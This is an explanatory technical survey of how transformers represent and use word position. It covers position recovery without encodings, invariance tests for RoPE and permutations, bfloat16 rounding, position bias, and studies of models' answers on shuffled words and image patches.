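Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that one layer is enough to compute the position. Suppose every text opens with a start token, and an attention head gives equal weight to all visible tokens, with a value of 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. At position t, the head averages one 1 and t − 1 zeros, so its output is 1/t. The small network after the attention step can convert 1/t into t. A later layer can then compute distances. If the token at position t has the query (1, −t) and the token at position i has the key (i, 1), their dot product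 is i − t.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that trained models without position encodings had attention patterns most similar to those of models with T5's relative encoding. They trained models on examples up to length 20 from ten reasoning and arithmetic tasks, then tested them on examples up to length 40. On texts longer than those in training, the models without encodings matched or beat the models with each explicit encoding they tested.

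That result needs qualifying. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that 1/t barely changes between neighbouring positions far into a text. The values for positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by about a millionth, so the weights must keep growing with length to tell them apart. The same paper found that absolute encodings generalised better than no encodings when training covered all positions, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues had trained their absolute encodings only on early positions.

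*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) describes another signal, which appears even before training. Tokens at positions 10 and 11 average over nearly the same set of earlier tokens, so their outputs are similar. If the values are perpendicular vectors of equal length and the weights are equal, the cosine similarity between positions m and n, with m < n, is √(m/n), which is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11 but 0.71 for 10 and 20. In untrained six-layer models, a token was more similar to the nearer of two earlier tokens in at least 97 per cent of comparisons after the first layer, compared with about half in the input vectors.

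### Exact relations for testing the code

The permutation proof also covers position encodings and masks if they move with the tokens. Let S be the table of content scores and B a table with everything that depends on position, including minus infinity for masked pairs. Then

softmax(P(S + B)Pᵀ)PV = P softmax(S + B)V

by the same steps as before. In a bidirectional encoder, which has no causal mask, the tester can therefore reorder the tokens together with their indices. If the source input is "dog bites man" with indices 0, 1, 2, the follow-up could be "man dog bites" with indices 2, 0, 1. Each token must get the same output vector in both runs, apart from rounding error. The other relation comes from RoPE, where adding a constant to every index must leave all outputs unchanged.

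| Model | Tokens and indices reordered together | Constant added to every index |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional, absolute encodings | Outputs reordered | No guarantee |
| Bidirectional, RoPE | Outputs reordered | Outputs unchanged |
| Causal, absolute encodings | Outputs reordered if the mask is reordered too | No guarantee |
| Causal, RoPE | Outputs reordered if the mask is reordered too | Outputs unchanged |

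Causal models need the extra condition because programs usually build the mask from the tokens' storage order, regardless of their indices. Anything else attached to a token, such as a padding flag, must also move with it.

A faulty program that ignores the supplied indices and counts the tokens itself can pass the RoPE test, because adding a constant to the indices has no effect on its output. The tester should also double every index, which changes the distances, and check that the output changes. The reordering test detects this fault directly, because the supplied indices no longer match the order of the tokens.

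### Moving the starting index in models with absolute encodings

Learned absolute encodings do not guarantee invariance to a constant shift of the position indices, although this invariance is desirable. A sentence means the same wherever it stands in a longer text, so a model should process it in much the same way at positions 1 to 10 and 101 to 110. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) tested this on four families of models in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* by shifting every index by the same amount, up to several hundred, without adding any text.

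The first test checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a lower perplexity than the ungrammatical one. Accuracy dropped sharply with the shift for GPT-2, OPT and BART, but not for RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in blanks. In GPT-2, more than 70 per cent of the sentences had their lowest perplexity when they started at the usual position.

OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters also did worse on most of six question-answering and classification tasks when the starting position was shifted, especially without worked examples in the prompt. Larger models were no more robust. But the effect was erratic, and many individual prompts gave the best accuracy with a shifted start.

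Models remained sensitive to position shifts after fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned models with shifts of 0, 100, 200 or 300 and tested each model at all four. Performance dropped when the test shift differed from the fine-tuning shift. It was also lower when both shifts were the same nonzero value than when both were zero, so the original training had left the models better prepared for the usual starting position.

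The results depended on how the testers shifted the text. All models did poorly until Sinha and colleagues kept the opening marker at its normal index and shifted only the rest. The models improved again when an end-of-sentence marker came before the text. In training, sentences at high positions normally follow other sentences and such a marker, so a text that starts at position 101 with nothing before it is an unusual input, much like a small photograph in a black frame. The failures show that the models did not learn to depend on distance alone, but they probably overstate how much worse a model reads a sentence in the middle of an ordinary document.

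Sinha and colleagues consider their test inapplicable to relative encodings because the model would compute the same distances after the shift. Since those distances should not change, the test can check whether code implements RoPE correctly.

### How rounding breaks the RoPE relation

In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the index-shift test on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with RoPE. They used 50 texts of 4,096 tokens each, shifted the indices by various constants, and summed the differences in attention weights over all layers and heads. The differences disappeared with 32-bit numbers but were clearly visible with bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which most large models are trained and run.

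A bfloat16 number has only two to three significant decimal digits. The program that Wang and colleagues tested rotates the queries and keys in 32-bit precision, then rounds them to bfloat16 for the dot product. Suppose q and k are both (1, 0) and the angle is one radian per token. The exact dot product for any two neighbouring tokens is cos 1 = 0.5403, but rounding the rotated vectors to bfloat16 gives 0.5391 at positions 0 and 1 and 0.5395 at positions 16 and 17. The results differ because the rounding errors depend on the absolute angles.

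Almost all of the difference in attention weights came from the first token. Without it, the other tokens kept the relative property. The first token's scores also differed more in longer texts, and the trained model had larger differences than one with random weights. Tests of exact relations usually use random weights and short inputs, so they would miss most of the effect.

To test whether the errors matter in practice, Wang and colleagues trained a model on long sequences of several documents, with a mask that kept each document from attending to the others. In one version the position indices ran through the whole sequence, and in the other they restarted at 1 for every document. The two versions are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the model with restarted indices consistently did better on a test of long-text abilities. The researchers suggest that RoPE behaves partly like an absolute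 encoding in bfloat16, but say this explanation still needs rigorous testing.

A model may therefore pass an index-shift test in one number format and fail it in another. In 32-bit precision, a clear difference suggests a fault in the code. In bfloat16, even a correct program produces differences, so the tester first needs to know how large those are.

### Absolute position in RoPE models

Even in exact arithmetic, a causal RoPE model can tell how far a token is from the beginning of the text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) trace this to two sources in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* One is the softmax. If the score depends only on the distance, as f(i − j), the attention weight is

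a(i, j) = exp(f(i − j)) / Σ exp(f(d))

where the sum runs over all distances d from 0 to i. The number of terms grows with i. If all scores are equal, for instance, a token gives itself a weight of 1/2 at the second position and 1/10 at the tenth.

The other source is the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its vector in every layer therefore depends only on that token, so if every input begins with the same marker, later tokens have a fixed reference point.

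This doesn't contradict the index-shift relation, because adding 100 to every index leaves the number of visible tokens and the first token unchanged. Putting 100 extra tokens in front of the text changes both, so a tester can't assume the output will stay the same.

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much adding absolute position to distance improved predictions of attention scores in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The gain was small, at most 5 to 24 per cent of the variance in any one head, and was concentrated in the first few tokens. They attribute 80 per cent of the gain among the first five tokens to the causal mask in Qwen, 62 per cent in Llama and 49 per cent in Mistral. These percentages are approximate because they come from removing the mask from models trained with one, which also changes what the other layers compute.

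### Small errors in the indices

Shifting all position indices by the same amount preserves the distances between tokens. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (Han and Ji, 2025) reports a test that does not preserve them, in which randomly chosen tokens were given slightly wrong indices inside the attention layers of a Llama 3.2 model. There is no exact relation to check in this case, so the test measures how well the model tolerates the errors. On questions about scientific papers, the model's accuracy was 42.5 per cent with correct indices, 42.4 per cent with a tenth of them off by up to five places, and 37.2 per cent with half of them off. Shuffling the same shares of words in the text had similar effects.

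Han and Ji explain the tolerance by how the model computes its attention scores. They found that the scores had a correlation of 0.96 with a sum of two parts, one depending on the query and the distance and the other on the query and the key, although RoPE could in principle make the effect of distance different for every key. In this sum, a wrong index changes only the part that depends on distance, so the model can still find a relevant word by its content. Randomly initialised weights don't show the pattern behind this, so the model must have learned it.

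Han and Ji's results don't give a flip rate because the accuracy figures are averages, and some answers may have changed from right to wrong while others changed from wrong to right.

### Why early and late tokens have more influence

*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes position encoding, which is how a model represents order, from position bias, which is how the architecture processes order. A model has a position bias if tokens at some positions influence the output more than tokens at others, regardless of content.

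Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the causal mask alone biases a transformer toward early tokens. They treat attention as a graph in which information moves from token to token, one step per layer. The first token can reach every later token, directly or through the tokens in between, and the number of these paths grows with depth. They prove that in a model made only of causal attention layers with bounded weights, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows.

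Real models don't look like this. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference mainly to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These connections let a token keep much of its own information, so more influence stays with recent tokens. The effect appears even with three tokens, as the next table shows. It gives each token's share of the influence on the last token's output, assuming every token attends equally to all visible tokens. In the right-hand column, each layer takes half of its output from the residual connection.

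| Layers | Attention only (first, second, third token) | With residual connection (first, second, third token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

After two layers with the residual connection, the middle token already has the least influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues propose that this U-shape helps explain why language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text.

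With a fixed half-and-half mix, the first token would still dominate in an infinitely deep model. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the first token doesn't dominate if the attention layers' contributions shrink fast enough with depth for their sum to stay finite. They don't claim that real models meet this condition, and real models have a finite number of layers.

Position encodings add a third influence. ALiBi always favours recent tokens because it subtracts more from the attention scores of tokens further back. With RoPE, the scores are sums of cosines, which rise and fall with distance, and *LLM Biases* (2026) concludes that the resulting bias need not favour either recent or early tokens.

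To test their theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the strength of the residual connections in pretrained models, predicted each input position's influence on the output, and compared the predictions with the measured influence. Over 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections. Because the predictions use the models' trained attention patterns, the close match doesn't mean that the architecture alone determines the bias. The theory also predicts influence rather than accuracy, and a token with little influence may still be enough for a correct answer.

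## Models that keep their answer when words are shuffled

Position encodings make word order available to a transformer, but the trained model may not use it. Shuffling the words of a sentence tests whether it does. Random order usually destroys the meaning, so the model's answer should change, or at least its confidence should drop.

Between 2020 and 2022, several research teams ran this test on language models and found that most answers stayed the same. Those models are now obsolete, but the possible reasons for the result apply to newer models too.

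### A hundred shuffles per sentence pair

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, tested models on pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one example, the premise says that boats lie within feet of some bars and restaurants, and the hypothesis is "There are boats close to bars and restaurants." The transformer RoBERTa correctly chose "entailment", and it chose the same label after the researchers shuffled the words of both sentences, turning the hypothesis into "bars restaurants are There and to close boats."

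The researchers trained each model on intact sentence pairs from MNLI, a large collection. They made 100 shuffled versions of each test pair, rearranging the two sentences separately so that no word kept its original place. They left out pairs with a sentence of five words or fewer, since five words have only 44 such arrangements.

A model that treats shuffled sentences as meaningless might label them all "neutral", and one that fails to interpret them might choose labels at random. A bag-of-words model, whose input records only which words are present, would give every shuffled version the same label as the original.

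Let r be the share of a pair's 100 shuffled versions that the model labels correctly. Sinha and colleagues use r to define several measures, which they call Permutation Acceptance. The table gives four of them for the large version of RoBERTa, which labelled 90.6 per cent of the original pairs correctly.

| Measure | Definition | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ω_max | Share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle | 98.7% |
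| Ω_rand | Share of pairs with r above one third | 79.4% |
| P^c | Average r for pairs that the model labels correctly in the original order | 70.7% |
| P^f | Average r for pairs that the model gets wrong in the original order but right in at least one shuffle | 38.3% |

P^c measures how consistently a model keeps its correct answers when the words are shuffled. A bag-of-words model would have a P^c of 100 per cent and a P^f of zero. On average, 29 per cent of shuffles changed a correct answer from RoBERTa, so it uses word order to some extent.

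### Why 98.7 per cent is misleading

The abstract of the study highlights the 98.7 per cent, but a maximum over 100 tries says little about how a model treats a typical shuffle. Consider a program that picks one of the three labels at random. Its chance of being right at least once in n tries is

1 − (2/3)ⁿ

which is 33 per cent for one try, 87 per cent for five and 98 per cent for ten. After 100 tries it is practically 100 per cent, so the random program would beat RoBERTa on this measure. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Ω_max approaches 100 per cent as the number of shuffles grows.

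The inflation can be large. On one part of ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy was 27.1 per cent, worse than guessing, but it labelled at least one shuffle correctly for 88.9 per cent of pairs. The higher figure doesn't show that shuffling helps the model, because picking out the successful shuffle requires already knowing the right label.

Ω_rand is stricter, although a random program would still score about 50 per cent. The average over all shuffles is easier to interpret, and the other measures allow an estimate. RoBERTa was right about 90.6 per cent of the MNLI pairs originally, and those pairs have an average r of 70.7 per cent. Nearly all the remaining pairs have an average r of 38.3 per cent. Together this gives

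0.906 × 0.707 + 0.09 × 0.383 ≈ 0.67

A single random shuffle would therefore lower RoBERTa's accuracy from 90.6 to about 67 per cent, which is still twice the accuracy of guessing. When RoBERTa labelled a shuffled MNLI pair correctly, it usually gave that label a much higher probability than the other two, so the correct answers were not lucky guesses.

### How people did on the same task

Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts in this kind of task, one of them a linguist, to label 200 shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. One expert got 58.1 per cent right and the other 37.8 per cent. The researchers concluded that shuffled pairs are harder for people than for the model.

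However, RoBERTa's score is perfect because the researchers used only shuffles that it had labelled correctly. RoBERTa had got half of the pairs right in their original word order and half wrong. On random shuffles of such a mixture, its expected accuracy is the average of P^c and P^f, or 54.5 per cent, which is close to the better expert's score. Even this comparison may favour the experts, since shuffles that RoBERTa gets right may contain more clues than usual. The experiment shows that people find shuffled pairs hard, but not that RoBERTa is much better at them.

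### The effect in recurrent and convolutional networks

Self-attention cannot distinguish one word order from another without position encodings, but this does not explain the effect here, because all the transformers in this study had them. The study also found the effect in networks without self-attention. The BiLSTM and InferSent are recurrent networks, and the ConvNet applies its filters to neighbouring words. The last column is estimated in the same way as for RoBERTa, and is given as a range where the published figures don't determine a single value.

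| Model | Accuracy, original order | Ω_max | P^c | Estimated accuracy, random shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 90.6% | 98.7% | 70.7% | 67–68% |
| BART, large | 90.2% | 98.9% | 68.9% | 66% |
| DistilBERT | 80.0% | 96.8% | 77.5% | 68–69% |
| InferSent | 65.8% | 90.4% | 84.2% | 64–68% |
| ConvNet | 63.1% | 92.6% | 77.3% | 59–61% |
| BiLSTM | 66.2% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 62–65% |

The recurrent and convolutional networks lost at most a few percentage points, while the two large transformers lost more than 20. By this measure, the transformers were more sensitive to word order, although their higher Ω_max seems to suggest the opposite.

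All six models had similar accuracy on shuffled pairs. This suggests that the words alone are enough to label roughly two thirds of MNLI pairs correctly, and that the large transformers' advantage on intact pairs depends on word order. Shuffling lowered the older networks' accuracy only slightly because they scored barely above two thirds on intact pairs.

The effect also appears in Chinese. On a collection of Chinese sentence pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy was 78.4 per cent with the words in their original order. Its P^c was 72.6 per cent, slightly higher than its P^c on MNLI.

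### Keywords and matching words

The tests may be too easy. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) examined tasks from GLUE, a set of language tests on which several models had already surpassed a human baseline. They trained three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on each task and selected examples that the model answered correctly. Each task has two possible answers, "yes" and "no" (or "positive" and "negative" for film reviews), and each answer was correct for half of the selected examples. The researchers then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Because every original answer was correct, the accuracy figures below also show how often the models kept their answers.

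| Task | What the model decides | Words shuffled | Groups of three words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE | Does one text entail the other? | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
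| QNLI | Does a passage answer a question? | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

On CoLA, the models called nearly all shuffled sentences ungrammatical. Half of the originals were ungrammatical too, so the models kept about 50 per cent of their correct answers. They could therefore detect shuffling when the task required it. On the other five tasks, they kept 76 to 89 per cent of their correct answers.

Swapping two nouns is a harder test because it often produces a fluent sentence with a different meaning. In one example, the passage says that a man named Phillips managed the Apollo programme. RoBERTa predicted with 99 per cent confidence that this passage answers the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", in which the two names are swapped.

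For film reviews, Pham and colleagues looked for the word that contributed most to RoBERTa's answer. They considered only reviews that the model classified correctly in each of five shuffles, about 65 per cent of the test set. The review was always positive when a dictionary listed the most important word as positive, and it was negative in 94 per cent of cases when the word was listed as negative.

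The researchers conclude that a single word is enough to classify at least 60 per cent of the reviews. This estimate is generous because the dictionary covered only 57 per cent of the important words, so the direct evidence concerns about 37 per cent of the test set. Also, the model's answer was correct in every selected case, and the method picked the word that best supported that answer, so some agreement between the word and the label was likely from the start.

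The evidence for QNLI is stronger because it includes an intervention. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations spread over its 12 layers. Pham and colleagues found 15 that matched similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their positions. Switching off these 15 heads lowered accuracy from 100 to 75.5 per cent on examples the model had originally answered correctly, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0 per cent. Matching words is therefore a substantial part of how the model solves this task, and shuffling the question doesn't interfere with it.

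### Can a model work out the original order?

A model may also keep its answer because the original order can be inferred from the words alone. For example, the words in "the hungry cat chased the scared mouse" can also form "the scared mouse chased the hungry cat", but the first sentence is much more likely.

In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) tested how often the original order can be recovered. Their program starts with the words in random order. It repeatedly cuts the text into pieces, rearranges them and scores the results with GPT-2, an early generative language model. It keeps the best new arrangement if that arrangement has a higher probability than the current one. The search stops after 128 attempts in a row without improvement.

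They then trained BERT on intact text and tested it on three versions of each task.

| Task | Original order | Random order | Inferred order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% |
| QNLI | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% |
| RTE | 64.8% | 56.5% | 64.8% |
| SST-2 | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

A system that never receives the original order can thus come close to the accuracy of one that does. But GPT-2 restored the order, with the help of a long search. BERT on its own lost 18 points on MNLI when the words were in random order, so it evidently doesn't do the same internally. We learn more from this result about English sentences, whose order is often predictable, than about what happens inside a classifier.

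GPT-2 relied heavily on token order when predicting the next word. Shuffling the last seven tokens reduced its accuracy from 38.1 to 14.3 per cent. When the researchers had it weight all 5,040 orders by their probability, accuracy rose to 36.3 per cent. The true order was the most probable in 83 per cent of cases.

Recovering the original word order gets harder as sentences get longer, and some plausible results have the wrong meaning. The program reordered the words of a sentence in which an essay by Mao Zedong furthers a thesis of Marx and Lenin, and produced one in which Marx and Lenin's essay furthers Mao's thesis. Guessing the most likely order fails when a sentence reports something unexpected, which is also when word order carries the most information.

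### What a word shuffle leaves intact

Shuffling words changes less of a text than it seems to, because each word keeps its spelling. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, measured two kinds of damage at the level of characters. The first measure is how many pairs of neighbouring characters survive, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is how far characters move on average, as a share of the text's length. If p(j) is the original position of character j, p'(j) its new position and k the number of characters, the average displacement is

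(1/k²) Σ |p'(j) − p(j)|

The researchers illustrate both measures with the sentence "The scholar is typesetting."

| Change | Result | Surviving character pairs | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled | scholar typesetting is The. | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Some neighbouring characters swapped | heT cshlori sa typeesttnig. | 0.32 | 0.04 |

They tested transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks on GLUE tasks with 50 variants of such changes. The score for surviving character pairs predicted the loss of accuracy much better than the displacement did. For example, swapping a tenth of the characters with their neighbours hurt RoBERTa about as much as shuffling all the subwords (the fragments its tokeniser splits words into).

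Swapping characters also breaks up the tokens a model knows, which might by itself explain the damage. To check this, Clouâtre and colleagues trained recurrent and convolutional networks that read single characters, and the correlation hardly changed. A transformer trained from scratch on each task was an exception. Its position encodings made a difference of only about two points, probably because a single task has too few examples for the model to learn to use them.

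The phrase "local structure" in the title can mislead because it mostly means intact words. The study explains why models can still use so much of the input after its words are shuffled, but it doesn't show that the order of neighbouring words matters. Pham and colleagues provide evidence that it does, since their models gave the same answer more often when groups of three words stayed together.

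Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of neighbouring words more directly. Models did better on shuffles that preserved more of the original word pairs, but the transformers still answered correctly on about 66 per cent of the shuffles that preserved the fewest. The transformers also did better when words ended up next to the kinds of words that usually surround them, such as an article next to a noun. The recurrent and convolutional networks did not, so the transformers may have been using remnants of grammar that the other networks did not use.

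### Models trained on shuffled text

In 2021, Koustuv Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on text in which every sentence had its words shuffled, then fine-tuned them on ordinary GLUE tasks. These models scored only 3.3 points below normal RoBERTa on average, while a version trained without position encodings scored 18.6 points below. The small drop from shuffling seemed to show that word order hardly matters even for learning a language, though it is puzzling that position encodings helped so much if the training text contained no order.

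Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that some order had survived the shuffling. The earlier researchers had shuffled whole words before the tokeniser split them into subwords, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also keep some original word pairs by chance.

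A weaker signal remained even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the subwords. Some words are more common in short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you", so a word is some evidence of where the sentence ends. To test this, they trained a small model on sentences filled with random words from the whole collection, which removed any link between words and sentence length. The regular pattern in the model's position encodings disappeared. Some of it came back when they drew words from different lists for short and long sentences.

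They also trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal vectors which of two words came first in an intact sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the classifiers were right 80.4 per cent of the time for normal RoBERTa, 71.8 per cent for the model trained on shuffled words and 50.2 per cent, or chance, for the model without position encodings. This test doesn't prove that a model has learned English word order, because a model can carry each word's position through its layers without using it to interpret the sentence.

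### Tasks that depend on order

If most GLUE tasks can be solved from the words alone, other tasks are needed to test whether models use word order. Ravishankar and colleagues used the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him" and asked who "he" is. To answer, a reader has to work out who explained the theory to whom, and in English only the order of the names shows this.

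The researchers fine-tuned the same three kinds of model on intact examples of such tasks. The table shows accuracy for six of them.

| Task | Trained on normal text | Trained on shuffled words | No position encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 61.6% | 59.7% | 55.6% |
| BoolQ: answer a yes-or-no question | 77.6% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 67.4% | 63.0% | 55.4% |
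| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 73.5% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| WinoGrande: a larger test like WSC | 62.9% | 55.7% | 52.7% |
| ReCoRD: fill in a missing name | 72.8% | 60.4% | 23.5% |

Training on shuffled words lowered scores by only 1.9 points on COPA but by more than 10 on WSC and ReCoRD. Fine-tuning on intact sentences didn't make up for the loss. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from superficial cues, which probably made word order matter more.

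These results agree with CheckList's, where models could rarely tell "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" from "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" Together they weaken any general claim that models ignore word order or that language doesn't need it. The same kind of model may seem almost unaffected by word order on one test and fail without it on another.

### Tests from 2026

In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) ran a shuffling test in five languages. They hid one content word, such as a noun or verb, in each sentence and had two multilingual transformers predict it. They used 286 to 304 sentences, depending on the model and language. The table shows how often XLM-R, one of the two models, predicted exactly the right word.

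| Language | Original order | All words shuffled | Only content words shuffled | Related words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3% | 0.6% | 16.6% | 7.9% |
| German | 33.8% | 1.3% | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| Spanish | 33.8% | 1.3% | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Russian | 29.3% | 1.3% | 14.7% | 7.8% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |

The last column gives results for swapping words that depend on each other grammatically, such as a verb and its subject. Full shuffling removed 91 to 98 per cent of the accuracy in both models. Even with five guesses allowed, the right word was among them at most 6.7 per cent of the time. Russian case endings mark the roles of nouns, which might have helped the model without word order, but they didn't prevent the drop in accuracy.

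The results differ from those of the earlier studies largely because the task is different. A classifier can recognise a positive review from the word "thrilling" in any position, but predicting the exact word missing from a gap depends on the words around it, and the shuffling moved the gap along with the other words. The study didn't test people, who might also do badly. XLM-R and the other model, mBERT, are several years old, and the researchers didn't fine-tune them.

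Feldman and colleagues suggest that swapping related words hurts English more than German because English relies more on fixed order. The share of words moved may also contribute. Swapping related words moved 46 per cent of the words in English and 34 per cent in German, while shuffling content words moved 16 per cent in English and 17 per cent in German.

In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether more recent models can restore scrambled text. A scrambled sentence often has several valid solutions, so the researchers used 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with a single accepted order. Their test, OrderProbe, includes all 23 wrong orders of each expression, for a total of 81,489 inputs. The models had to give both the original expression and its meaning.

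Without step-by-step reasoning, the twelve models restored between 12 and 31 per cent of the expressions. The small model Qwen-3-14B did best with 31.1 per cent, followed by Qwen-3-VLThink with 30.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 30.5 per cent. GPT-4o reached 23.3 per cent. People restored 46.5 to 88.6 per cent of the same inputs, depending on the script. A random pick from the 23 other orders would be correct about 4 per cent of the time if all four characters differ.

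The models often gave a plausible meaning for a scrambled phrase without giving its correct order, so a model doesn't have to restore a phrase to respond sensibly to it. However, the separate characters can also mislead a model. The Chinese expression for a woman's extreme beauty literally describes toppling states and cities, and Qwen-3-8B explained its scrambled form as the destruction of a country or city.

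Asking for a line of reasoning before the answer helped eleven of the twelve models. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20.1 to 62.2 per cent, so a model that scores low without reasoning may still have the necessary knowledge. Scores also varied by script, averaging 25.2 per cent for simplified Chinese and 5.7 per cent for Korean. A single Korean syllable usually gives fewer clues than a Chinese character, which has a meaning of its own.

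Frequent expressions were easier to restore, which suggests that memory helps. Kang and colleagues also found low scores on invented expressions and argue that memory can't be the whole explanation. But an invented expression has no customary order for a model or a person to know, which weakens this evidence. The twelve models predate the leading systems of late 2026, and short idioms are a narrow sample of language, so the scores don't measure how well current models restore ordinary sentences.

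### Training models to reject shuffled input

Developers can train a model to be less confident about shuffled input. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI as usual but added a shuffled version of each sentence pair. On the shuffled pairs, they trained the model to spread its probability evenly over the three labels.

Accuracy on intact MNLI pairs stayed at about 91 per cent, while Ω_max fell from 98.4 to 32.8 per cent. Zero isn't a reasonable target for Ω_max without a "reject" label, because a model that gives every shuffled pair the same label will still be right about a third of the time. The measured values, between 32.8 and 33.4 per cent on all test sets, fit that behaviour. The researchers nevertheless saw room for improvement because no model came close to zero.

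Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to distinguish real sentences from copies with two random words swapped, then trained it on the actual task. On RTE, the share of correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling fell from 80.8 to 64.0 per cent. Average accuracy on intact text rose from 72.2 to 73.2 per cent on RTE and by at most 0.14 points on three other GLUE tasks, but fell by 0.28 points on film reviews. Greater sensitivity to word order thus had little effect on accuracy, as one would expect on tasks that depend mainly on keywords.

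A model that rejects jumbled text may still confuse "dog bites man" with "man bites dog". Both are grammatical, so learning to detect bad grammar doesn't help the model tell them apart. A developer who wants a model to get the roles right has to train and test it on fluent sentences that differ in who does what.

### Is answering a scrambled question a defect?

Sinha and colleagues argue that shuffled sentences have no truth conditions, meaning that no state of the world would make them true or false. One shuffled sentence therefore can't entail another, so they consider the task undefined and a confident answer of "entailment" a mistake. Pham and colleagues likewise expect a system that understands language to reject a shuffled sentence, or to do no better than chance if it can't reject it.

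Human readers aren't always sensitive to word order either. Pham and colleagues cite work by Mollica and others in which scrambled sentences produced as strong a response in the brain's language areas as normal ones, provided that related words stayed close together. Ravishankar and colleagues add that the response fell to the level for unconnected word lists when the scrambling moved related words far apart. Another study cited by Pham and colleagues found that people may disregard word order when one interpretation is much more plausible than the others. The ability to extract a likely meaning from damaged text is useful, for example when someone types a few words in no particular order into a search engine or chatbot.

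An unchanged answer is a failure only when the shuffled words no longer support it. "Thrilling are the performances film" is clearly praise, and a sentiment model that rejected it would be less useful. But "flight Lima Oslo" could mean a flight in either direction, so a booking system should ask. Random shuffling produces both kinds of input, and a high rate of unchanged answers doesn't show which kind is responsible. Swapping the cities in "a flight from Lima to Oslo" is a clearer test, because both versions are fluent and a system that books the same flight for both has certainly made a mistake.

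## Shuffled image patches and scrambled captions

Researchers apply word shuffling to images by cutting a picture into a grid of equal tiles, rearranging them at random and checking whether a classifier still gives the same label. Every tile keeps its content, so fur still looks like fur, but a dog's head may end up below its paws. Some researchers count an unchanged label as robustness and others as a fault.

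### What each architecture predicts

A vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels splits a 224-by-224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Shuffling image tiles that match these patches only reorders the tokens. Without position encodings, the scores must stay the same for any weights and any arrangement, apart from rounding error. This also holds for a 2-by-2 or 7-by-7 grid, whose tiles contain whole patches. A 4-by-4 grid has tiles three and a half patches wide, so it cuts through some patches and the scores may change.

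When patches are shuffled in a model with absolute position encodings, each patch keeps its content but gets the encoding of its new position. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* that shuffling the patches is therefore equivalent to shuffling the encodings. This follows from the exact relation for tokens reordered together with their indices, and testers can use it to check the code in the same way.

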